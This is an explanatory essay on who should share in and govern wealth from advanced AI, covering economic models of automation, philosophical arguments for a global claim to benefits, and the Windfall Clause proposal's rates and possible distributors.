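# Who Should Share in AI Wealth, and Who Should Vote on It

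## Three questions about AI wealth

An AI windfall is an extremely large gain from advanced artificial intelligence that goes to a few companies or countries. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do. If one of them succeeds, its owners could collect income that now goes to workers around the world. Economists, philosophers and some of these companies have proposed ways to share such a gain, including taxes, corporate pledges, public funds and payments to every living person.

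Many of these proposals cross borders, which makes it hard to decide how to treat dictatorships. If a fund holds AI profits that its founders promised to humanity, someone has to decide whether a dictatorship's government gets a vote on what the fund does and whether its people get a payment.

### Claim, payment and vote

That decision combines three questions of who has a claim to benefit, who receives the money, and who votes on the rules. A claim concerns what the owners of AI morally owe everyone else. A payment is a transfer to a particular account. A vote is power over the fund, including other people's payments.

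The people with a claim to AI wealth, the people who receive it and the people who vote on it may not be the same, as an invented case shows. A fund owns $10 trillion of shares in AI companies and pays out 4% a year, or $400 billion. Split equally among 8 billion people, that makes $50 each. Karvia, a country of 30 million under a general who seized power, would account for $1.5 billion a year. The fund's founders may believe that every Karvian has as good a claim as anyone else. They could pay Karvians directly, through their phones, and refuse the general a vote. They could instead give Karvia a seat like any other state and send the $1.5 billion to its treasury. The general would then control both the money and the vote, and a Karvian farmer, whose claim was the reason for the payment, might receive nothing. If the founders found no safe way to reach Karvians, they could hold the money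 in trust for them, and the farmer would have a claim but neither a payment nor a vote. A rich democracy might take its seat on the board but decline the $50 per person.

A government can also share AI wealth without believing that the recipients have a claim to it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish sharing to promote growth in poorer countries from sharing for strategic reasons, such as drawing other states into common safety standards or countering a rival's influence. A government could pay Karvia to sign a safety agreement without thinking that it owes Karvians anything.

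*Benefit-sharing* means giving others money, access to AI systems or resources, without giving them a say in decisions. *Power-sharing* means giving them a say, for example through votes or a veto. The farmer's $50 is benefit-sharing and the general's seat is power-sharing. Large transfers can also share power, because a government with a large income that nobody can revoke may spend it on an army. Equity, meaning ownership shares in a company or project, can be either, since some shares carry votes and others do not. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, for instance, countries outside the project would receive equity if they are in good standing, while the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

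Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that benefit-sharing on its own can reproduce dependence. They give the example of global health, where poorer countries provide genetic material for research but usually don't receive the resulting products. Clare and colleagues see the same danger and add that a leading AI state might regard the dependence as an advantage. If a country builds its budget around payments that it has no vote on and the sender can stop, it will find it hard to oppose the sender.

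### From wages to capital

All of this matters only if AI concentrates wealth. The economic case that it will begins with how national income is divided between pay for work (the labour share) and income from owning things (the capital share). In the United States, the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official statistics that *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reproduces, so the decline began well before today's AI.

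*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why it has been slow and why that might change. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less, and the carpenter's hands, now scarcer, earn more. Capital and labour have mostly been complements in this way, and the capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. A robot that swings its own hammer removes this limit. Each new robot is about as useful as the last, so owners can keep accumulating them without driving down their own returns, and the capital share climbs towards 100%.

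Labour's future share of income depends largely on whether some work remains that people value and only people can do. If it does, goods made by machines become cheap, spending shifts to whatever still needs human labour, and labour's share could even rise.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey from September, work through three scenarios that differ on this point. Their model has two complementary inputs, physical capital and instructions. Physical capital includes computer chips and robots, and instructions come from human minds or AI software.

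| Scenario | Human work | Who earns the income in the long run | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Necessary throughout | Workers and owners of physical capital; the share of AI software shrinks towards zero | Rises, then falls back towards its earlier level |
| Partial automation | Necessary for some essential tasks | The same groups, after a longer transition | May stay high for longer, then falls back |
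| Full automation | No longer necessary | Owners of physical capital take nearly everything | Approaches the inequality of capital ownership |

Under partial automation, workers keep their share of income because they move into tasks that machines cannot do, which pay well because they are essential and scarce. Under full automation, workers lose this protection. More surprisingly, AI software also ends up with almost no share of income. Anyone who has the software can copy it onto whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and its owners collect the return. Growiec and colleagues expect the software's share to fade, perhaps after soaring at first. If they are right, a scheme that charges only the companies that train AI models would collect from the right firms only for some years.

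These results describe where an economy ends up, with no dates or probabilities, and they assume that without new policy the ownership of capital stays as unequal as it is now. They also concern shares, and a smaller share of a larger total can be more money. *Resolving the automation paradox* proves that in a competitive economy wages peak at a certain labour share, and that above this level more automation raises wages even as labour's share falls. It estimates that further automation would increase average wages. This is a good reason not to treat every fall in the labour share as a loss for workers, but it is less reassuring about full automation, when no one would need to hire people.

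### Few owners, in few countries

A shift from wages to capital would matter less if everyone owned capital. Economists measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel report a coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares. If every household held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient of American incomes to about 0.75. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and automation would add little to the value of a modest house. Even fewer people own shares in unlisted start-ups than in listed companies.

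AI computing power is also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These numbers are rough because the ownership data miss some chips, as Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* notes, and smugglers have moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million top-end chips, or their equivalent, into China. Even the upper figure is less than a tenth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives for the whole world.

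Poorer countries have many workers, and losing that advantage could hurt them more than owning few chips. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest because better equipment could quickly make their many workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this catch-up growth and leave countries' relative incomes roughly in proportion to the capital each had at the start. Oil or minerals would help some poorer countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

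Damage could come much earlier than full automation. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, considers an accounting firm whose customers are all local and which replaces some of its staff with AI agents from a foreign supplier. Part of what the customers pay now goes abroad, and the country has to earn that money through exports. In the simplest version of the model, where exporters buy no agents and trade balances, national income is

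*E* = *Y* / (*a* + *b* × *m*)

where *Y* is the value of the goods the country could trade abroad, *a* and *b* are the shares of spending that go to such goods and to local services, and *m* is the part of local-service revenue that goes to foreign agents. Take *a* as 0.3 and *b* as 0.4 (numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic). With no agents, income is 3.33 times *Y*. When a tenth of local-service revenue goes abroad, it is 2.94 times *Y*, about 12% lower.

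The loss depends on wages already being as low as workers will accept, so that displaced accountants do not simply move into other work. It also depends on how buyers and suppliers split the saving. Starting from Brazil's national accounts, Levy Yeyati calculates that once the foreign supplier keeps more than about 15% of what agents save in local services, further use of them lowers the country's output net of payments for the agents, even if they cost the supplier almost nothing to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66%, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad. Consumers may still gain because accounting gets cheaper. Levy Yeyati has no data on how many tasks agents have replaced or on the terms suppliers obtain, so these results describe what could happen in Brazil, not what has happened. They do show why national politics may fall short. Brazil could tax its own firms'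 purchases of agents, but the supplier's profit belongs to people abroad, under a government Brazilian accountants cannot vote for.

The World Bank is more hopeful. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly improve their power supply, internet connections, skills and institutions. The Bank estimates, as reported by MyJoyOnline, that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2% in high-income countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are more pessimistic about the gap between countries. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies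 as in low-income ones, and that better preparation would narrow the difference without closing it. The two forecasts, which both describe something well short of full automation, are compatible because a poor country can grow faster than before and still fall further behind.

### How large the gains are

Nobody knows how large the windfall will be. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, another IMF paper, value the working time that AI already saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. They call the figure indicative, and it rests on usage data from one company, Anthropic. It also measures time saved, not profit that could be shared out. They find that in developing economies virtually all of the value arises within a small group of professionals.

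Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews one study that finds AI adoption reduced employment in American local labour markets, another that links exposure to AI with rising employment in Europe, and a third that finds workers took up chatbots quickly, with little effect on their pay or hours in the first years. Long-run growth forecasts vary even more, because they depend on how much work AI can take over and what then limits growth.

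### Ways of sharing

The proposals fall into four broad groups, which differ in who makes the decisions. A government can tax capital, robots, computing power or tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) and distribute the proceeds, perhaps as a universal basic income; Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess several such taxes. The legislature then decides, but it has to take into account that owners can move their capital abroad. A company can pledge to give away its profits above some threshold, and it also chooses who benefits unless the pledge provides otherwise. The public can own part of the industry, either through a public wealth fund that holds shares for a population and may pay each person a regular dividend, as in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for an American fund, or through a stake that each person holds directly. Growiec and colleagues favour spreading ownership of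 capital, or taxing capital to fund a basic income, because almost all income would go to capital under full automation. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Lastly, companies and governments can make AI itself more affordable, through lower prices in poorer countries or subsidised computing power. Clare and colleagues think access may be relatively easy to arrange, though it needs safeguards against misuse, while money leaves recipients freer to choose what they need. Whoever runs the AI system can still raise the price or cut off the service.

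## The argument that everyone has a claim

A government can share AI wealth purely for its own advantage, but a scheme that pays the whole world is usually based on the idea that people everywhere have a moral claim to part of the money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend this idea in detail in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the wealth, although they write in their own names.

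The argument begins with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies it could have saved died. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the patent for free. Almost everyone would say Volvo behaved better. It is harder to say whether the Chamberlens were only ungenerous or withheld something other people had a claim to.

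### What the claim covers

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim is that, for advanced technologies, "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use". They call a technology advanced if it profoundly affects many parts of life and could create enormous value, depending on how people distribute and use it. If AI fell short of that, the claim might not apply to it. "Everyone" includes people who did nothing to help build the technology. "Materially" means that a person must actually get something, so a free chatbot does not benefit a fisherman who has no electricity.

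Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. They treat a right to a say in how it is governed as a separate matter, though they think such a right probably exists too. They leave open how much people should receive and in what form. Free services, lower prices or cash from redistributed profits could all satisfy the claim, and inventors and investors may still receive more than other people. They rule out only a right to keep the whole benefit. Their slogan, that the benefits of advanced technology "belong to the world", sounds more radical than their position, because a company could satisfy the claim and remain extremely rich. They call their case *pro tanto*, meaning that it gives a real reason to share that other considerations could outweigh.

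They give five arguments, since no single one covers every person, every technology and every level of wealth.

### Basic needs

On the human rights argument, every person has a right to the things a minimally decent life requires, such as food, shelter, health care and education. If people cannot secure these things without a particular technology, or if the technology is the best feasible way to secure them, they have a claim to it that can override the owner's wish to keep control. Patients in an epidemic, for example, have such a claim to the only drug that works. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 goes further and gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits.

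Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet necessary in this sense for most of its uses. They expect that to change if AI becomes important enough to health and education, partly because the rights cover more as technology advances. For example, a decent life today includes antibiotics, which nobody could have demanded in 1800.

Many philosophers think the duty to provide the benefit falls first on states. When a state fails, the duty passes to whoever is able to help, which could be a company with a powerful AI system. Others think that everyone has the duty directly but may choose how to fulfil it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that on both views, the people who control a technology must do at least their fair share, and perhaps more when others do less than theirs. They prefer sharing technology to sending money, partly because foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions. That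 is a good reason to be wary of aid between governments, but a much weaker objection to cash paid directly to people.

As they admit, this argument no longer applies once people have what they need. One person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day. Even if these 800 million people had nothing, raising them to that line would cost $876 billion a year, not counting delivery. The invented fund in the last section paid out $400 billion a year, so a fund a little over twice as large could cover the whole cost. But equal payments to everyone would be a poor way to do this. Dividing the $400 billion equally gives each person $50 a year, or about 14 cents a day, while dividing it among the poorest tenth would give them $500 each. An argument from basic needs therefore supports payments to poor people rather than an equal dividend, and it would leave most of a very large windfall unallocated.

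### Doing good cheaply

Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such ceiling. Its most demanding form is act consequentialism, which holds that people must always do whatever has the best overall outcome. Under this theory, a company that could raise living standards everywhere but chose to enrich a few shareholders would be acting wrongly. Many philosophers reject the theory because it is too demanding and permits harming some people to benefit others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on a weaker principle that most people accept, that people should do something extraordinarily good if they can do it with little sacrifice.

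But advanced AI is very expensive to build, and sharing the profits may cost its owners a great deal. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be compared with the good it does. Giving up tens of billions of dollars could count as a minor cost if it transformed hundreds of millions of lives. But if any sacrifice is small whenever the gain is large enough, the moderate principle becomes nearly as demanding as the theory it was meant to replace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers, such as Richard Miller, also count the absolute cost. They suggest that well-designed institutions could share the gains and still give inventors a return.

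A second difficulty matters more for a theory of claims. A rich woman may have a duty to give to charity even though no particular charity can demand her money. Similarly, a company might act badly by hoarding its profits without wronging anyone in particular. Beneficence gives the company a strong reason to share, but we need more argument to show that a farmer in a poor country can demand a share.

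### Place of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country. Neither child did anything to deserve the difference. Luck egalitarians, who think it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, conclude that the lucky have a responsibility to reduce such gaps. Unequal access to major technologies is one cause of inequality between countries, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the owners of AI should use it to reduce that inequality.

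Under this argument, people do not have to be starving to have a claim, and the claim lasts as long as the unfairness does. It would entitle them to whatever offsets the disadvantage of where they were born. Someone born in Norway to well-off parents has no such disadvantage and would contribute to the scheme instead, so the argument supports a claim for most of humanity but not quite everyone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider why anyone should redistribute technology when they could redistribute money instead. They answer that technology shapes what people can earn later, and that rich countries are not sending enough money in any case. A deeper objection is that an unfair situation does not by itself oblige anyone to fix it. They largely maintain their position, replying that most people do treat fairness as a reason for action. They offer little to persuade readers who do not share that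 intuition.

### Shared knowledge

The fourth argument is that everyone has a claim to AI wealth because of where AI came from. Every invention builds on ideas, data and methods that people have accumulated over thousands of years, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the global tree of knowledge. AI systems rely on the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole and learn from text that millions of people wrote. No company could have produced all this by itself. Senator Bernie Sanders uses a version of this argument to support an American fund.

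There are two arguments that everyone has a claim to AI wealth. The first is that science is a practice that generations have kept going for the common good. The sociologist Robert Merton identified a norm among scientists that whoever draws on the common pool should also add to it, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think AI developers have taken on the same obligation. The second is that fairness requires everyone who contributes to a joint effort to get something back. The people who support innovation now include teachers, taxpayers, rare-earth miners, and workers who keep the power on and the trains running.

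The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a well-known objection to arguments of this type. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. You have enjoyed listening, and now they tell you it is your turn to give up a day to do the same. Nozick thought you had no obligation to do it, because people cannot put you in their debt by giving you things you never asked for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies, unlike passive listeners, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. They add that Nozick was asking whether the neighbours could force you to contribute, and that you might have a duty of fairness to take your turn even if they could not.

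This is a good reply, but it does not show what the companies owe. The argument from the past most naturally calls for a return in kind, such as publishing methods or releasing a model for anyone to use, which adds to the pool the companies drew from. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think this is always enough, or always safe, because some knowledge can do great harm. They would let a company hold back dangerous knowledge and instead provide useful services or invest in the health and education of future contributors. So the argument does not establish a right to free access to the model.

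A right to a share of the profits is also hard to derive. If two people carry a piano that neither could lift alone, the fact that both were necessary does not tell them how to split the fee. Common knowledge was necessary for AI, but so were the chips, the engineers and the investors' money. Companies that failed drew on the same common knowledge as those that succeeded. Many contributors have also already received some payment through wages, prices and taxes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that this payment was fair, and they quote the philosopher John Broome's view that even weaker claims require some satisfaction. They establish that contributors should get something in return, which could be money or access, but how much is an open question.

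The argument also applies well beyond AI. A bakery relies on chemistry, bookkeeping and the germ theory of disease, none of which its owner invented. If using common knowledge creates a debt, the bakery has one too, which is an argument for ordinary taxes on all businesses. AI differs because developers train their systems directly on other people's work. That would give the strongest claims to the people who wrote the books, code and web pages.

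A claim that depends on contribution favours countries with long-established universities, large research budgets and a lot of online writing. A language with few websites supplies little training text, and a fishing village on a remote island supplies less. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this problem and argue on practical grounds that, because nobody can measure each person's contribution, it is best to make sure that everyone benefits. This justifies including everyone as a rule of thumb, but not giving everyone equal shares. Rough measurement is also possible, since an AI company could count how much of its training text came from each language.

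They also mention the idea that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common, which would entitle the fishing village to a return on the minerals in every chip. Another argument, which they list without developing, fits AI better. Building advanced technology exposes people everywhere to risk, and those who impose a risk may owe compensation. The villagers face the dangers of AI even if they have never written a web page.

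### What inventors may keep

Nozick's wider theory would protect the profits even if AI companies had benefited from everyone's work. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he holds that people are entitled to what they own if they originally acquired it fairly or received it through a voluntary transfer from someone who was entitled to it. He adds only that past violations of these principles should be put right. Under this theory, the result does not have to be equal or match what people need or deserve.

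To show why, he asks the reader to start from any distribution of wealth they consider just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The distribution is now unequal, but every spectator chose to pay, so it is hard to see who has a complaint. A supporter of Nozick's theory would make the same argument about an AI company, since its investors risked their own money, its engineers accepted their salaries and its customers bought subscriptions.

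Nozick does set one limit, which is that taking something out of common use must not leave other people worse off than they would otherwise have been. He thinks inventors usually stay within it. A researcher who creates a new drug and sells it only on her own terms takes nothing from the patients, since the drug would not exist without her. Losses from ordinary competition do not count either, so an accountant who loses work to an AI system could not object on this ground. It seems to follow that the Chamberlens did nothing unjust by hiding their forceps. Nozick does think, however, that a patent should not stop someone who invents the same thing independently.

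Many people will find the result about the forceps hard to accept, but the theory itself also faces objections. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that ownership is a relation with other people as well as with a thing. If I own a machine, everyone else has a duty to leave it alone. Libertarians have to explain how one person's act of inventing can impose that duty on billions of people who never agreed to it. In a related objection, Pogge argues in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* that Nozick treats a free market without redistribution as the natural starting point and anything else as interference, when both are sets of rules that a society can choose between. AI companies depend on copyright, contract law and limited liability, all of which governments created and could have written differently.

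Nozick's principles could also count against the companies. Suppose a novelist had a right to refuse the copying of her books, and a company trained its system on them without asking. The company would have acquired that material unfairly, and under Nozick's theory it would have to make amends to her. Her claim would come from having been wronged, so a neighbour who had written nothing would not share it.

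Even a reader who accepts all of Nozick's theory could support some kinds of sharing. Nozick objects to force, so his theory conflicts with a tax or a compulsory transfer of shares, but it allows a company to give its profits away or bind itself by contract to do so.

### Whether justice stops at the border

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's last argument is that principles of justice apply to the existing world economy. Within a country, philosophers commonly hold that the state has to justify its laws to the people who must obey them, and that this requires a fair distribution of wealth and opportunity. The world economy resembles a state in that it depends on cooperation, powerful institutions enforce its rules, and nobody can really opt out of its effects. Some of its rules are also plainly unfair to poorer countries, including trade rules that often protect industries in rich countries. Those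 who gain most from the system therefore have a duty to help correct it, and sharing AI wealth would be one way to do so. How much a person could expect depends on the theory of justice. Charles Beitz and Simon Caney would apply the same principles across the world as within a state, while others defend weaker global principles.

Thomas Nagel rejects the comparison in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). He thinks that distributive justice, which compares how much different people have, applies only among people who live under the same state. He does not deny that place of birth is arbitrary or that world poverty is a disaster, and he believes that everyone has a duty to rescue people from starvation and preventable disease and to respect basic rights.

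Nagel's reason is that a state forces its citizens to obey its laws, but also makes those laws in their name and expects them to accept its authority. Because citizens in this sense make the system together, they can ask why it leaves some of them so much worse off than others. Having a large effect on someone is not enough to create this claim. Immigration laws change the lives of people who are turned away, but the state does not make these laws in their name or ask for their support. He says the same of trade agreements, since governments negotiate them for their own ends and international bodies act for states, not individuals.

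Applied to AI, this would mean that a Brazilian accountant who loses income to an American supplier can demand justice from Brazil but not from the United States. If the poorest countries reached a decent minimum, nobody abroad would have to share anything more. Nagel remarks that this view is very convenient for people in rich countries, but that this does not make it false. He finds the choice difficult and says only that the view is probably right.

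Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, thinks Nagel's position relies on the idea that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. A state is an agent because it has central procedures for deciding and enforcing, but millions of people making separate, innocent decisions are not. Miklosi argues that this requirement cannot be defended, and that even if it could, Nagel's account of authority would apply to the system of states as a whole. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, also deny that global justice has to wait for a global state. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Cohen and Sabel defend global principles weaker than those within a country.

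Nagel had considered a sliding scale of this kind, in which closer institutional ties create stronger duties. He found it less plausible than either full global justice or none, because trade is still a bargain however much of it there is. This is the weakest part of his case. A trading relationship between two countries can be very one-sided and very hard to leave, and it seems odd that it should create no duties of fairness until the countries share a government.

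Nagel says in a footnote that even a colonial or occupying government owes justice to its subjects, because it claims authority over them and expects their support. By that standard, an international AI project that issued binding rules to the whole world and claimed to act on everyone's behalf would probably owe justice to everyone. Nagel notes that rich countries want stronger global institutions for their own purposes, but do not want the demands for fairness and democracy that would follow.

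John Rawls, the most influential political philosopher of the last century on distribution, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Within a country, he allowed only inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Between countries, Rawls (1999) asked for much less in *The Law of Peoples*. Well-ordered societies have a duty to help societies whose circumstances prevent them from having just or decent institutions. That duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still relatively poor.

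Rawls defends the cut-off with an example that the Mises Review, a libertarian journal, quotes with approval. Two countries start out about equally rich. One invests in industry, and the other prefers a more leisurely life. Some decades later the industrial country is twice as wealthy. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax it for the benefit of the other, because both made free and responsible choices. The reviewer adds that this reasoning would also undermine Rawls's own theory of justice within a country, because an industrious citizen could likewise object to paying for a leisurely neighbour.

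Other critics would resolve the tension in the opposite direction. Pogge observes that the world order fails each of the tests Rawls applies within a country. People in different countries do not have similar influence over the decisions that affect them or similar chances of a good education, and world inequality is not arranged to benefit the worst-off. In a later article, *“Assisting” the global poor*, Pogge (2004) calls it a serious error to treat what rich countries owe as assistance.

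Rawls's example is also a poor match for AI. His two countries began as equals and chose different paths, but most poor countries never had the option of building a leading AI company, and the accountants in Brazil did not choose a life of leisure. The example does weaken the luck argument in one respect, since it shows that some differences between countries come from decisions their people are responsible for.

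For now the disagreement matters less than it appears to. Kamminga writes that Rawls's duty seems to require rich countries to support poor ones far more generously than they have. *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?* reports that many critics of the duty agree it would end much of global poverty. *Global justice without end?* (2005) keeps the cut-off for the duty but raises the target to an adequate standard of living. Nagel, Rawls and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could all support the same first payments from an AI fund. They would disagree once extreme poverty had ended and the fund was still growing, which would happen sooner with a very large windfall.

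### People under a dictatorship

All five arguments concern individuals, so a person living under a bad government does not lose their claim, and the claim does not pass to that government. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow states to deliver benefits, but only as one possible intermediary. The reason for including the farmer in Karvia, the invented country ruled by a general who seized power, depends on the argument, and so does the best way to pay her.

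Her claim from basic needs probably gets stronger, because her own state is failing her and the duty passes to others who can help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also say that human rights limit how anyone may use AI, and they would restrict uses that help authoritarian states watch their people. A fund's founders would have reason to send food, medicine or cash and to keep surveillance tools away from the general's police.

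Beneficence makes the payment depend on results. Suppose the general takes 60% of the $1.5 billion due to Karvians each year. His people still receive $600 million, but he has $900 million to spend on soldiers. If the soldiers do more harm than the payments do good, the fund should stop paying until it finds a safer route. The farmer would lose her money through no fault of her own, and beneficence would give her no grounds to complain.

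The argument from place of birth gives her an especially strong case, because being born under a dictator is as much a matter of luck as being born poor. It would also cover a Karvian with a comfortable income, whose bad luck is political. Money could make up for only part of that bad luck.

Shared knowledge does not depend on the form of government. Andrey Kolmogorov set out the modern foundations of probability theory, which machine learning relies on, while living in Stalin's Soviet Union. But if public spending on schools and laboratories counts as a contribution, the general could say his government contributed and ask for its share. The best answer is that the money came from Karvians, who paid the taxes and did the work, so the return should go to them.

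The argument from economic institutions bears most directly on the general. Under present international rules, whoever controls a country can sell its oil and minerals, and borrow money that later governments have to repay. This makes seizing power more profitable. Karvians can therefore complain about the countries that uphold the rules as well as about the general. A fund that paid his treasury would add AI income to what he could gain by force. Nagel would not give the farmer a share of the windfall once her basic needs were met. But he thinks actively supporting an unjust regime is an offence against justice, so he too would have reason to object to paying the general.

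## The Windfall Clause

None of these arguments gives the Karvian farmer anything she could enforce in court. In January 2020, six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, proposed the Windfall Clause, an early attempt to turn the moral duty into a contract. An AI company would promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became extreme. The EA Forum's *windfall clause* entry credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity.

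In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) offered a set of rates, a legal defence and three ways of spending the money. They presented these as a starting point and said they were not very confident that companies should adopt such a clause. No company is known to have signed one.

### The rates

The proposal defines windfall profits as extremely high yearly profits, before income tax, and suggests 1% of world output as a rough threshold. A fixed dollar threshold would work badly because AI might make the economy grow so fast that a trillion dollars in profit would no longer be extraordinary. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax. The dollar amounts below are based on current world output of about $120 trillion a year.

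| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In today's dollars | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a $3 trillion profit in a year, or 2.5% of world output. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. On the next $1.08 trillion it owes 1%, which is $10.8 billion, and on the remaining $1.8 trillion it owes 20%, which is $360 billion. The total is $370.8 billion, about 12% of its profit. Split equally among 8 billion people, that is about $46 each. A company would have to make a profit of about $5.5 trillion to pay the $876 billion a year that could bring the poorest tenth of humanity up to $3 a day.

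When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only company with profits above 0.1% of world output. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%. The clause's 1% rate is roughly the share of profits that a typical large American company already gives to charity, and its 20% rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate. They included the 1% rate so that a company would get used to paying while the sums were small. A company earning $150 billion today would owe $300 million. Those early payments would also be evidence in court that the company had meant to bind itself.

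### Who would spend the money

The company would pay a separate organisation, the distributor, which would spend the money or pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues set four requirements for it:

- Effectiveness, meaning that it does as much good as possible with each dollar, or at least reduces the harm that AI causes.
- Security from improper influence, for example by having two people approve every payment, publishing the reasons for decisions and rewarding whistleblowers.
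- Political legitimacy. Because the clause is supposed to benefit everyone, everyone should have some voice, perhaps by electing some of the decision-makers, through international organisations or through a right to sue.
- Acceptance by the companies, which may mean giving them some influence over the spending.

"The Windfall Clause" acknowledges that these requirements can conflict. A company that influences the spending is one of the powerful interests that the safeguards are meant to keep out, and voters may not choose the projects that do the most good per dollar. The paper also leaves open whether a global scheme should give equal shares to states or to people, and whether poorer states should get more.

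They sketched three possible distributors.

| Distributor | Who decides | Who chooses them | Do governments vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Experts in fields such as public health and economics, from different countries | Left open | No |
| Windfall Trust | Trustees who must act for all living people equally | Left open | No |
| AI for Good Fund | An oversight body that could include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives | Voters choose the elected representatives; the rest is left open | Yes, through their seats on the oversight body |

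The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would make grants to the projects that improve people's lives most for the money. Its rules could forbid managers to approve grants that mainly benefit their own country and limit how much any one country receives. Its charter could give an outside group the right to sue managers who neglected the fund's purpose. A Karvian doctor could serve as a manager without representing the general, and a Karvian clinic could receive a grant. But the managers would decide what Karvians need, and Karvians would have no control over who the managers were.

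Under the Windfall Trust, everyone alive, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary. The farmer would then have a legal right as well as a moral claim, because beneficiaries can sue trustees, though that might be hard to do from Karvia. Beneficiaries might also vote on whether the trust should offer to buy the company. O'Keefe and colleagues left for later the question of how to run a trust for billions of people. A later project, also called the Windfall Trust, is working on a dividend for every person.

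The AI for Good Fund would pay specialised teams to use AI for goals that almost all governments have endorsed, such as the United Nations' targets on poverty and health. It is the only one of the three with seats for governments, but the sketch has no rule on which governments would get them or how many votes each would have, so the general could have a seat. The oversight body could fund only the teams, so he could not vote money into his own treasury, but he could help choose what they worked on.

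All these votes concern the proceeds. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately avoided the question of who should control advanced AI, and they would want any shares a company used as payment to be non-voting. The clause would therefore share the benefits of AI without sharing control of the technology, though a distributor with elected members would share power over the money.

### Why directors could sign

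Directors of an American company have to act in the company's best interests, and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Its courts let directors make donations that could benefit the company, for instance by winning goodwill, and they rarely second-guess such decisions. The donations have to be reasonable, and for guidance the courts look to the tax rules, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this point, the two sides disagreed about whether a gift to a museum came to 7% of the company's income or more than 15%, and the court approved it without settling the question. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe counted seven cases in which shareholders had challenged corporate giving, and the courts upheld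 the gifts in all of them.

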